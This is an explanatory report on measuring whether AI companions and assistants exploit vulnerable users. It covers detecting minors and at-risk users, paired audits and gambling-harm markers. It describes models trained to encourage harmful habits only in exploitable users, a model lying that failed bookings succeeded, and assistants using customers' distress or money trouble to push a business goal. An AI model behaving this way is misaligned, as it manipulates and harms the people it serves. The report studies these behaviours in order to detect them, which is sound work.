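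When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Such a small minority can be enough if the model can tell users apart. If it could not, encouraging everyone's bad habits would please 2% of users and displease 98%, so doing so would increase its total reward only if each gameable user's approval outweighed the disapproval of 49 others. A model that can recognise gameable users earns the highest possible reward by encouraging bad habits only in them, because it keeps everyone else's approval.

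The clue can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one follow-up, gameable users and the others differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target users who liked red. In another, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. However, half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results do not show that a model could find a 2% minority from conversation alone. Williams and colleagues note that when a user's type is unclear, the proportion of gameable users should influence the model's behaviour.

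Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to reveal the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in a separate booking task it led the model to switch from lying that failed bookings had gone through to a subtler tactic, talking users out of booking.

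The experiment provides strong evidence that training caused the harmful behaviour, since the model behaved well before training and badly afterwards, but only weak evidence that exploitation harmed anyone. The provider's "gain" was a rating, not time or money, and the therapist sent only one reply per conversation. The users were simulated, with vulnerabilities written in by the researchers, and another language model judged whether the replies were harmful. A harmful reply may have little effect on the person who reads it, which is why *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model manipulates separately from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does.

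Later work with real people supports part of the mechanism. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. The two models with extra training on people's preferences scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (which includes claiming shared experiences and fostering emotional connection), on scales from 1 to 10. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers allowed for reply length. So people reward some of what critics of companion apps worry about, at least in the short term. The study did not test whether training singles out vulnerable people. Tailoring a model to each individual raised its ratings by only about 1.5 points out of 100, compared with training on everyone's preferences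 together.

Kirk and colleagues also give reason to distrust simulated users. They had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as the humans did, but predicted individual preferences poorly. Shown a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they valued relationship-seeking less than people did. A simulation like the one by Williams and colleagues could therefore understate the reward for emotional closeness as easily as exaggerate the reward for encouraging a bad habit.

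### The differential effect

To test for exploitation in real users, researchers first have to write down their *estimand*, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate: for whom, compared with what, on which outcome, and over what time. The most useful one here is the *differential effect*, which is the effect of a design on at-risk users minus its effect on other users. Let *h* be the share of a group who come to harm, with R for at-risk users, O for others, E for the engagement-optimised version and N for a neutral version:

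$$D = (h_{R,E} - h_{R,N}) - (h_{O,E} - h_{O,N})$$

Imagine a companion app with 1,000,000 users, of whom 5% are at risk. Over three months, the following shares would come to harm under each version:

| | Users | Engagement-optimised | Neutral | Effect | Extra people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users | 50,000 | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 4,000 |
| Other users | 950,000 | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 9,500 |

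The differential effect is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points. Comparing harm among at-risk users and others under the engagement-optimised version alone would give 14 points, but half of that gap would exist under the neutral version too. Jiang and colleagues apply the same double subtraction to chatbot replies to separate the targeting of vulnerable customers from a general increase in pushiness.

Even when the differential effect is large, most of the harm can fall on users who are not at risk. In this app, they make up 9,500 of the 13,500 extra people harmed because their group is much larger. The differential effect on harm also does not show that the company gains from the vulnerability. Researchers can test that by replacing harm with time or spending in the same formula. If the engagement-optimised version raised use equally in both groups, the design would be more dangerous for at-risk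 users, but there would be little sign that the extra engagement depended on their vulnerability.

The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose that in a different app the engagement-optimised version harms 20% of at-risk users, against 12% under the neutral version, and 5% of other users, against 3%. The risk is 1.67 times as high in both groups, so a study that reports ratios would find no differential effect. A study that reports differences would find effects of 8 and 2 percentage points, a differential effect of 6 points. Many studies report odds ratios instead, which here would be 1.83 and 1.70. Which group shows the larger effect can also depend on the scale. If harm rose from 12% to 18% in at-risk users and from 2% to 4% in other users, the difference would be larger for at-risk users, but the ratio would be larger for other users.

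These calculations are all correct, but differences are usually more useful for deciding whether to act, because they translate directly into numbers of people. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, and publish all four percentages so that readers can calculate the results on the other scales. In the first imaginary app, the scales give the same direction, since the risk is 1.67 times as high for at-risk users and 1.2 times as high for others.

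### Worse off than with what?

The figures above compare two versions of one app. Suppose that 22% of the at-risk users would have come to harm over the same three months with no chatbot at all. The company could then truthfully say that its engagement-optimised app reduced harm by 2 percentage points compared with no chatbot, and a critic could truthfully say that it increased harm by 8 percentage points compared with the neutral version.

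A comparison with no chatbot is the right one for a parent deciding whether to allow the app, or a government considering a ban. It is weak evidence about exploitation, because a user can be better off with the chatbot and still be exploited, just as the hiker can survive because of the water and still be charged an unfair price. A comparison with a human answers a different question, such as whether a chatbot can replace a counsellor. It cannot isolate the effect of engagement optimisation, because a counsellor differs from a chatbot in nearly everything, including cost, skill and availability at three in the morning. It also doesn't compare the chatbot with a design that the company chose not to release.

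The neutral chatbot fits the four-part test best, but researchers must define "neutral". One reasonable choice is the same model, persona and memory, without the training or features meant to increase use. If researchers remove too much, people may find the chatbot dull and leave, and the comparison will then be partly with no chatbot or with a competitor's. Researchers should therefore follow everyone who started on the neutral version, including those who left, and record what they used instead, if anything.

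### If users keep coming back

The most direct objection to a claim of exploitation is that users can delete the app. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as *revealed preference*. On this view, someone who returns to an AI companion every evening has shown that it is better for them than the alternatives, and they know more about their own evenings than a researcher does. More engagement would then mean that users are better off, and the claim would usually fail.

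In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. Consumption alone does not show whether a person wants more.

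They turn this into a model of a user with two "selves". The thoughtful self decides whether to open the platform and gets value *v* from each item, such as a post or video. Its time would otherwise be worth *W* per item. After each item, there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The impulsive self simply reacts, and with probability *p* an item draws it straight into the next one, whatever the thoughtful self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The average length of a session and its average benefit to the thoughtful self are

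$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted and the second covers the part they could not stop.

Take *v* = 3, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0. The user views five items on average, for a benefit of 10. If the platform offered content that people want more of, raising *q* to 14/15, the average session would triple to 15 items and the benefit would rise to 30. Raising moreishness to 10/11 instead would produce the same average session length, but the benefit would fall to zero. If moreishness rose any further, the thoughtful self would stop opening the platform. In this model, whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

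This can happen even when a platform aims only to make its users happy, as the one in the model does. It goes wrong because it treats engagement as a measure of happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that doing so would be reasonable if no content were very moreish and all of it were about equally valuable. They describe a second way for engagement to mislead, in which content takes longer to deliver what the user came for. A chatbot that spreads one answer over ten messages would be an example.

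They suggest asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing that with how much they actually spend. In the example, the user of the moreish version wanted five items and got 15, while the user of the better version wanted all 15. The gap is a useful sign of moreishness but a poor target for a company to minimise, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it.

The model describes feeds, not conversations, and assumes that the content does not adapt as the user goes along. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the idea to users who try to steer an algorithm, and gives the example of a chatbot psychologist. The thoughtful self decides whether to start a session, but the impulsive self determines how long it lasts. That would make return visits better evidence of what people want than session length, although opening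 a companion app can surely become a habit too. Some direct evidence also shows that behaviour and stated preference differ with chatbots. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people said they preferred the AI model they had engaged with first or most only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

The reply shows that engagement can't settle whether companion apps exploit their users, not that the apps do. A researcher who counts every long conversation as harm is also reading too much into engagement. If an adult has thought about it and wants to keep talking, that is fairly good evidence against exploitation. The same answer is weaker evidence from a 13-year-old, or from someone whose chatbot has been confirming a delusion, because the wish to continue may be part of the problem. For these users, researchers also need evidence that doesn't depend on the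 user's own judgement, such as whether they are sleeping, attending school and still seeing their friends.

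## Identifying minors and at-risk users

Researchers can measure whether an AI affects at-risk users differently only if they can tell those users from everyone else, and no method does this without error. A child can enter a false birth date, a depressed adult can skip a mental health survey, and heavy use alone is weak evidence that someone is at risk.

### Who belongs in the group

Some vulnerabilities, such as youth or a chronic illness, last for years, and researchers can record them once, at enrolment. Others are temporary, and someone may be at risk only for the fortnight after a bereavement. If a quarter of users have one two-week crisis a year, only about 1% are in crisis on any given day, so a study that asks once whether users are in crisis will miss nearly all of those who have one that year. Researchers who ask repeatedly can also compare how the same person uses the product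 during a crisis and outside it.

People disagree about which signs in a conversation indicate risk. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao et al., 2025) compared how eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology judged real Character.AI conversations. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up, while the experts looked for repetition and duration. A single mention may be the only sign of a new crisis, but a pattern over weeks is better evidence of a lasting problem. A study's results will be hard to interpret if it gives new crises and lasting problems the same label.

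Official categories identify vulnerable users only roughly. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among "vulnerable" children. The survey counted children as vulnerable if they received special educational support or had a health condition that needed professional help. This definition includes a sociable child who sees a specialist for well-controlled asthma but excludes a friendless child with no diagnosis. Age limits are also imprecise. The paper describes adolescents as capable of sound reasoning in neutral settings but more prone to risk when social feedback or immediate rewards are involved. That changes gradually, so results by year of age are more informative than a comparison of minors with adults.

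Researchers must not define the at-risk group by dependence on the product, because the product may cause that dependence. Suppose they treat heavy users of the imaginary companion app as the at-risk group. Under either version, 400 users who were vulnerable from the start become heavy users. The engagement-optimised version also turns 600 other people into heavy users. At the harm rates given earlier, 48 of the 400 (12%) come to harm under the neutral version. Under the engagement-optimised version, 80 of the original 400 and 36 of the 600 newcomers come to harm, or 116 in 1,000 (11.6%). The engagement-optimised version therefore appears slightly safer, even though it raised the risk for both kinds of user.

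To avoid this, researchers should define the group from information that predates use of the product, such as a diagnosis or a baseline questionnaire. Dependence on a different app can count, since the product did not cause it.

### Declared, estimated and verified age

Asking for a birth date is easy, but most errors probably overstate the user's age. A 12-year-old who wants the full product has a reason to claim to be 18, while few adults have a reason to pose as children. Accounts registered to minors should therefore belong mostly to minors, but those registered to adults include an unknown number of children.

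*Age verification* checks an identity document or another trusted record. It is harder to fool, although a child can borrow a parent's card. Some people will also leave rather than show a chatbot company their documents. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards, but these also depend on someone telling the company which users are children.

*Age estimation* infers age from a face, a voice, writing or behaviour. ChatGPT estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18 and adds protections if so. Adults misjudged as minors can restore full access with a selfie checked by an outside identity service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can change later and move an established adult account into the teen version. If researchers group people by the current estimate, some could switch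 groups mid-study, so it is better to use the age estimated at enrolment throughout.

ChatGPT's age detection has made errors in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained of being stuck in teen mode. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a week in which testers for Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's media, sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts about things like puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. Neither report gives an error rate, because complaints don't show what share of adults were misclassified, and adults pretending to be children may not behave like them.

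The chatbot acknowledged the stated age in one of its replies, but the account remained classified as adult. A chatbot can therefore adapt its conversation to a child whom the company still classifies as an adult. An investigator who relied on the company's records would put that child in the wrong group.

Researchers have measured error rates for voice-based age estimation. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children aged about 5 to 11 to general-purpose AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered "yes" between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the model and the recordings. All the speakers were children, so the study does not measure how often the models would mistake an adult for a child.

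A single error rate can hide the effects of repeated attempts and refusals. In tests with background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in only 6.1% of its answers, but it was asked 27 times about each child and judged 67.9% of the children to be over 13 at least once. A child who can retry an age check therefore has a much better chance of passing than the error rate per attempt suggests. On six-second clips, an OpenAI model was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave, but counting each refusal as "child" reduces the figure to 14.7%, and counting each as "adult" raises it to 80.1%.

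Stewart and colleagues also found a software fault that had scrambled the recordings before they reached Gemini. The model still returned confident estimates, including an age of 48 for a seven-year-old. Researchers should therefore test the whole system on people of known age, and test it again after every update.

Many chatbots receive only text. When Stewart and colleagues gave the models written transcripts of 30-second recordings, Gemini and the OpenAI model each judged more than half of the children to be over 13, far more than when given the audio. Longer conversations give more clues. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers hints such as school timetables and parental rules, and checks that each hint concerns the speaker and not, say, the speaker's daughter. The system identified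 90% of minors (its *sensitivity*), and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors (its *positive predictive value*).

That second figure depends heavily on the proportion of minors, which was half in the test. The results imply that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults (a *specificity* of about 94%). If only 5% of an app's users were minors, the same system's positive predictive value would fall to about 43%, so most of the users it flagged would be adults. It might do better with ordinary adults, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately included adults who were hard to distinguish from teenagers. But the dialogues were synthetic and in Chinese, and real children may leave fewer clues. Human readers averaged 72.6% accuracy on a harder selection of the dialogues, so having staff review doubtful cases would not eliminate errors.

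### Questionnaires and signs of distress

Unlike age, loneliness, depression and money trouble have no single correct value, and researchers usually judge other measures of them against a questionnaire. Questionnaires can cover life away from the product, which usage records cannot. However, people may hide their difficulties or fail to recognise them, and those who are struggling may be more or less willing than others to take part. Any cut-off score also puts some people who are nearly alike into different groups.

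Conversations can reveal distress without anyone asking about it. *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models* (Smith, Peters and Reiter, 2024) trained a language model on posts from a German gambling forum. When the model flagged a post for signs of problem gambling, it was right 95% of the time, but its F1 score of 0.71 implies that it found only a little over half of the posts with such signs. A detector like this is useful for finding clear cases, but the people it doesn't flag are not a clean comparison group, because they can include people whose signs it missed.

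Distress detectors may also be slow to notice a new crisis. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. In the tests that Fowler describes, new accounts on which a supposed teenager disclosed a crisis for the first time triggered no alerts, even after an hour of conversation. The only four alerts came from accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that its systems can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but the testers also saw failures after that. If this pattern is typical, a study that used such alerts to identify at-risk users would find people with long-running troubles more often than people in a sudden crisis.

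### Markers of harm in online gambling

Online gambling companies have worked for years on detecting at-risk users, and they have unusually full records, covering every bet, deposit and withdrawal. Some countries also require them to look for signs of problem gambling. Germany, for instance, requires licensed operators to run algorithms that flag potential cases.

The algorithms detect *markers of harm*, patterns of play that tend to accompany gambling problems. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a simple version that major British bookmakers helped to develop. It uses nine markers, including late-night play, failed deposits and more frequent deposits. Each marker is scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 triggers some form of intervention. When researchers applied the markers to past betting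 records, fewer than 1% of players reached that level on an average day.

In October 2025 the European standards body CEN approved a common set of markers of gambling harm, published as *Online gambling* (2025). Its nine core markers include changes in the size or frequency of bets, according to Gaming Intelligence's *New standard identifies nine core markers that could predict risky gambling behaviour*. According to BSI's *Online gambling markers of harm*, the standard sets no thresholds and does not specify what a company should do about a customer who shows the markers. Two companies could therefore both comply while flagging very different numbers of people.

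More elaborate systems learn the pattern from data. Developers summarise each customer's play over a period such as 30 days, add a *label* indicating whether the customer has a problem, and train a model to predict the label. The label determines what the model learns to recognise, and the model can then score customers whose status is unknown.

One common label is *self-exclusion*, a customer's own request to be barred from gambling for a time. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 25,720 players in six European countries to predict who would self-exclude the following month. Only 414 did. The best models had an *area under the curve* (AUC) between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the country. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen self-excluder a higher score than a randomly chosen other player, so guessing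 would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

Self-exclusion is a poor proxy for harm, although it is convenient because companies already record it. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm*, a review of 31 studies and 11 commercial systems by Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, reports that only a small minority of people with gambling problems self-exclude. Some people without problems also self-exclude. In one study that Auer and Griffiths cite, about half of the players who chose a six-month exclusion had opened their accounts less than a week earlier and had gambled little.

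People with gambling problems who never self-exclude may also differ from those who do. Earlier self-exclusions and changes to spending limits were among the strongest predictors in the study by Hopfgartner and colleagues, so the models partly learned to recognise customers who were already trying to control their gambling. Customers who never ask for help appear in the training data as people without a problem, so the model learns to overlook others like them. The self-exclusion label also depends on the company, since more people will self-exclude where the option is easy to find. The self-exclusion rate ranged from 1.1% of players in Germany to 6.2% in Spain.

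Account deletion would be no better if chatbot companies used it in the same way, because people delete apps out of boredom or to save money, and the most dependent users may be the least likely to leave.

Questionnaire answers are a better label than self-exclusion, and more of the studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed used them (12, against five), but they still depend on who comes forward. Auer and Griffiths trained models on 1,287 casino customers who had completed the PGSI unprompted. Players had to find it in the "Responsible Gaming" section of the casino's website, so the sample probably over-represents people who already suspected a problem. The two models achieved AUCs of 0.73 and 0.67, according to *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a review protocol.

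The University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* summarises a more recent evaluation, which invited customers to take part and linked 1,470 Australian bettors' Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) answers to their account records. The models identified 65–76% of high-risk customers and correctly classified 71–84% of the others as not high-risk. Between a third and a half of the customers they flagged were high-risk. Models using thirty days of records performed about as well as those using six months.

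Adding two survey questions, about how satisfied people were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had, raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85. Nearly all of the gain came from the satisfaction question. Some of that gain may be artificial, since people who admit to trouble in one answer may be more willing to admit it in another. Even so, a chatbot researcher with a limited budget would probably learn more from a short questionnaire than from another five months of logs.

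These figures would be worse in a population with fewer problem gamblers. Even with the best sensitivity and specificity in the Australian results, only one in five flagged customers would be high-risk if the true share were 5%. Marionneau and colleagues criticise the field's reliance on AUC because it ignores how rare the problem is, so a model can have a respectable AUC even when most of its flags are false alarms. Only three of the studies they reviewed used a measure that accounts for that rarity.

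Most of the models also identified harm that had already occurred. That may help a company decide whom to contact, but it does not show who was vulnerable before they began to gamble. Detectors can also become outdated: *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) lists changing behaviour as a recurrent reason why models lose accuracy. Companion apps may replace their underlying AI model several times a year, so they would have to recheck their detectors often. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) calls for the shared datasets and agreed measures that outsiders need to compare systems.

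Using a company's risk score in research can also produce a circular result. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* used scores from Mentor, an algorithm that sorts customers into four risk levels every day. Mentor uses changes in customers' loss limits to set those levels, so a link between the two was partly built in, as the study acknowledges. A chatbot company's "dependence score" would have the same problem if it included hours of use and a researcher then tested whether high scorers used the app more.

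### How misclassification changes the result

Suppose the imaginary app's operator has a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is better than the Australian gambling models on both counts. It sorts the million users as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Other users | 47,500 | 902,500 | 950,000 |
| Total | 87,500 | 912,500 | 1,000,000 |

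The positive predictive value is 40,000 ÷ 87,500, or 46%. More than half of the flagged users are not at risk, because a 5% error rate in a group of 950,000 produces 47,500 false alarms.

The engagement-optimised version raises harm by 8 percentage points among at-risk users and 1 point among others. Flagged users are a mixture of the two, so the effect among them is 4.2 points. Among unflagged users it is about 1.1 points. A researcher who compared flagged with unflagged users would therefore find a differential effect of about 3.1 points, when the true figure is 7. In general,

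$$D_{\text{observed}} = D_{\text{true}} \times (\text{PPV} - u) = 7 \times (0.457 - 0.011) \approx 3.1$$

where PPV is the positive predictive value and *u* is the share of unflagged users who are at risk. A company could report the smaller number in good faith, and a study would need many more participants to detect it.

Reducing false alarms does more to fix this than catching the at-risk users the classifier misses. If the classifier caught every at-risk user but still flagged 5% of other users, the observed effect would rise only to 3.6 points. If it still missed a fifth of at-risk users but flagged only 1% of other users, the observed effect would be 5.6 points.

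Researchers can also correct the estimate by dividing it by the term in brackets, provided they know the error rates for this app's users. Using error rates from elsewhere can give the wrong result. If the specificity were really 90%, the observed effect would be 2.0 points, and a correction that assumed 95% would give 4.5 instead of 7. It is safer to estimate the error rates by giving a careful questionnaire or clinical interview to random samples of flagged and unflagged users.

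The correction assumes that the design affects at-risk users in the same way whether the classifier catches or misses them. This may be false, because people who write openly about their distress are easier to detect and may also be more affected by the chatbot. The classifier can also exaggerate the effect if it reads conversations from late in the study and flags people because the chatbot has already harmed them. Running it only on messages sent before the design could have had much effect reduces that risk.

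### What a provider can do with the answer

Once a company can detect vulnerability, it can use the result to protect people or to make money from them. A companion app that detects signs of loneliness could switch off its relationship score and suggest that the user call a friend, or it could adopt a more affectionate persona and offer a discount on the premium plan. Marionneau and colleagues found a gambling software vendor whose platform offered both kinds of use, with the same customer groupings available to guide harm-reduction interventions, promotions, and efforts to stop customers leaving.

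Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge that companies could misuse their findings to reinforce problem gambling. They argue that restraint is also good for business, because customers stay loyal to companies they see as responsible. This may be true of most customers, but it protects those who would find it hard to leave less well. A company can also exploit users without a separate detector. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned during training which simulated users would reward harmful replies.

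If the imaginary company moved all 87,500 flagged users to the neutral version, it would prevent 3,675 of the 13,500 extra cases of harm, or 27%. Most of the remaining cases would occur among users who don't meet the study's definition of at-risk. Moving everyone to the neutral version would prevent all 13,500 without requiring the company to identify anybody, but users who prefer the engagement-optimised version for good reasons would lose it.

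When more than half of the flags are false alarms, the response should also be easy for a wrongly flagged person to live with. Offering a break is reasonable on weak evidence, but locking an account or calling a parent is not. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their age detector alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions, and want people to be able to appeal.

Detection also reduces users' privacy. To find those who are lonely or frightened, a company has to analyse what all its users tell a chatbot in confidence. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents wanted broader oversight, whereas experts preferred to involve others only in a crisis. Teenagers who expect a parent to hear about every sensitive topic may stop mentioning such topics, which would also make detection less accurate.

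Stored conversations can outlast the company's promises about them. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that a bidder in a bankruptcy case has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories, provided the records can be transferred without new consent from users. Researchers can avoid adding to these stored records by recruiting volunteers, running the classifier where the messages are already stored, and keeping only the resulting label and the date it applied.

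## Testing how the agent treats vulnerable users

Researchers can test how a chatbot treats vulnerable people by writing to it as invented users, so they don't need to read anyone's private messages. In a *paired-conversation audit*, they send it two conversations that differ only in a sign of vulnerability and compare the replies. Economists study hiring in a similar way, by sending employers matching CVs under different names. Outsiders can run an audit without the company's help. A good audit shows whether the sign of vulnerability changed the chatbot's replies, but not how such replies affect people.

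### How to run a paired audit

Investigators first choose the behaviours to look for and define them before seeing any replies. For a companion app, the list might include discouraging a user from visiting friends or making them feel guilty for leaving. The definitions also have to exclude innocent replies, such as a kind response to bad news, which uses the news without exploiting it.

The two messages in a pair should be identical apart from one sentence. Jiang and colleagues used "Money is extremely tight for me right now" in one and "Money is not an issue for me right now" in the other. Stating the opposite keeps the messages similar in length, but the chatbot could exploit either statement, since a customer with money to spare is also an attractive sales target. A third version that doesn't mention money would show which sentence had changed the replies. A chatbot should answer a 13-year-old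 differently on many subjects, so a test that varies age should measure whether the harmful behaviours become more common.

Investigators keep everything else the same, including the persona, the earlier messages and the model version. They start each conversation in a new account or with memory off, so that one test cannot affect the next. They send both messages at about the same time, in case the company updates the app. Because chatbots' replies are partly random, investigators also have to send each message many times.

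People or language models then score the replies without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote them. Hiding the user's message from the scorers would reduce bias further, but some replies can't be judged without it. Whether "this will put your mind at rest" exploits a user's anxiety depends on whether the user mentioned any.

If a language model does the scoring, people should score a sample as a check. Simple agreement is misleading when the behaviour is rare: two scorers who each flag a random 10% of replies will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

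$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If those two scorers agreed on 91% of replies, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The last step is to compare the rates. Suppose the engagement-optimised version of the imaginary companion app answers 30% of goodbyes with a guilt trip when the user has mentioned being lonely, and 22% when the user has mentioned a busy social life. Under the neutral version, the rates are 10% and 8%. The engagement-optimised design adds 20 percentage points for the lonely user and 14 for the other, a difference of 6 points. With 200 replies to each user from each version, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points either way, too wide to distinguish it from zero. With 2,000 replies in each group, it would be about 3 points.

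An outsider can usually test only the version on the market. They could find the 8-point gap between 30% and 22% but could not tell how much of it came from engagement optimisation. The company could test both versions, and so could a regulator with the power to demand them.

### Assistants with something to sell

Jiang and colleagues audited 15 language models acting as customer service assistants. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, 45 in each of 12 areas such as health, housing and travel, each with two options for the customer. They first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the decision only if the model clearly favoured one. They then added a sentence to the hidden instructions that a business can give its chatbot, telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option. In one example, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher.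 Before the instruction was added, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the instruction, when the customer said money was tight, it recommended the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

One customer disclosed distress, money trouble, little knowledge of the subject or having nobody to talk to, and a matching customer stated the opposite. The researchers also varied the model's instructions, which gave it no goal, an open goal, a goal it had to conceal, a goal described as company policy, or a goal with points for success. They collected two replies for every combination, 619,600 in total.

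Two language models scored each reply. It "pushed" if it steered the customer towards the company's option, and it "exploited" if it used the disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. Jiang and colleagues then calculated

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

where *e* is the share of replies that exploited the disclosure. This is the same double subtraction as in the differential effect.

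Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine models with downloadable weights, an openly stated goal raised the share of replies that pushed from 13.9% to 54.1%. The targeting effects in those nine models, in percentage points, depended on what the company wanted:

| What the customer disclosed | All goals | Costlier or faster option | Skipping a safeguard |
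|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 |
| Money trouble | 10.4 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | 2.7 | −1.5 |

The models used distress mostly to sell something more expensive or faster, and money trouble mostly to talk people out of a precaution, such as finishing a course of antibiotics. The zero for customers with nobody to talk to is an average of two small but statistically significant effects in opposite directions. When the company wanted a more expensive or faster choice, the models exploited isolation slightly more than its opposite. The negative figures for little knowledge mean that the models exploited a customer's claim to expertise more often than an admission of ignorance.

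Not every model targeted vulnerable users. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini did push, but it exploited money trouble less than financial comfort. In one reply, it advised a customer short of money against the $120 seat selection it was supposed to sell. Gemini-3.6-Flash, Google's newest model in the test, did target vulnerable users, with effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money trouble.

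The company's goal was always a sale or a skipped safeguard, not a longer conversation, so the results don't show that companion apps single out lonely users to keep them talking. Isolation might also matter more for an app that sells companionship than for an airline. When the models exploited the fact that a customer had nobody to talk to, they most often offered to be someone the customer could rely on. The same design could test engagement if "keep the customer talking" replaced the sales goal.

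Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to detect exploitation from the conversation alone, as a consumer watchdog might. The best program judged whether replies that pushed the company's option exploited the customer's situation. It was right 79% of the time when it saw only the reply and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half the replies were exploitative. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time. Screening all replies is harder, because exploitation is less common. In a set where 9.1% of replies exploited the customer, one leading detector missed about a third of the exploitative replies, and about a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative.

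The detector also missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of matching customers who weren't vulnerable, perhaps because sympathy and pressure use similar words. That would bias an audit that relied on it. Suppose a chatbot exploited 30% of vulnerable customers and 20% of others, and the detector missed 25% of the first group's cases and 12% of the second's. The measured rates would be 22.5% and 17.6%, a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of 10. Auditors should therefore check a scorer against human judgments separately for each group.

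### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied behaviour much closer to engagement optimisation. They noticed that people often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three sets, and rose above half in the longest conversations. The app can detect from a goodbye that the user wants to leave, while it can still reply.

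The researchers tested six companion apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a four-message chat and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". No real user was leaving, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The researchers used a new account or a fresh chat each time so that memory could not carry over. Two of the researchers read the replies and agreed closely on which were manipulative.

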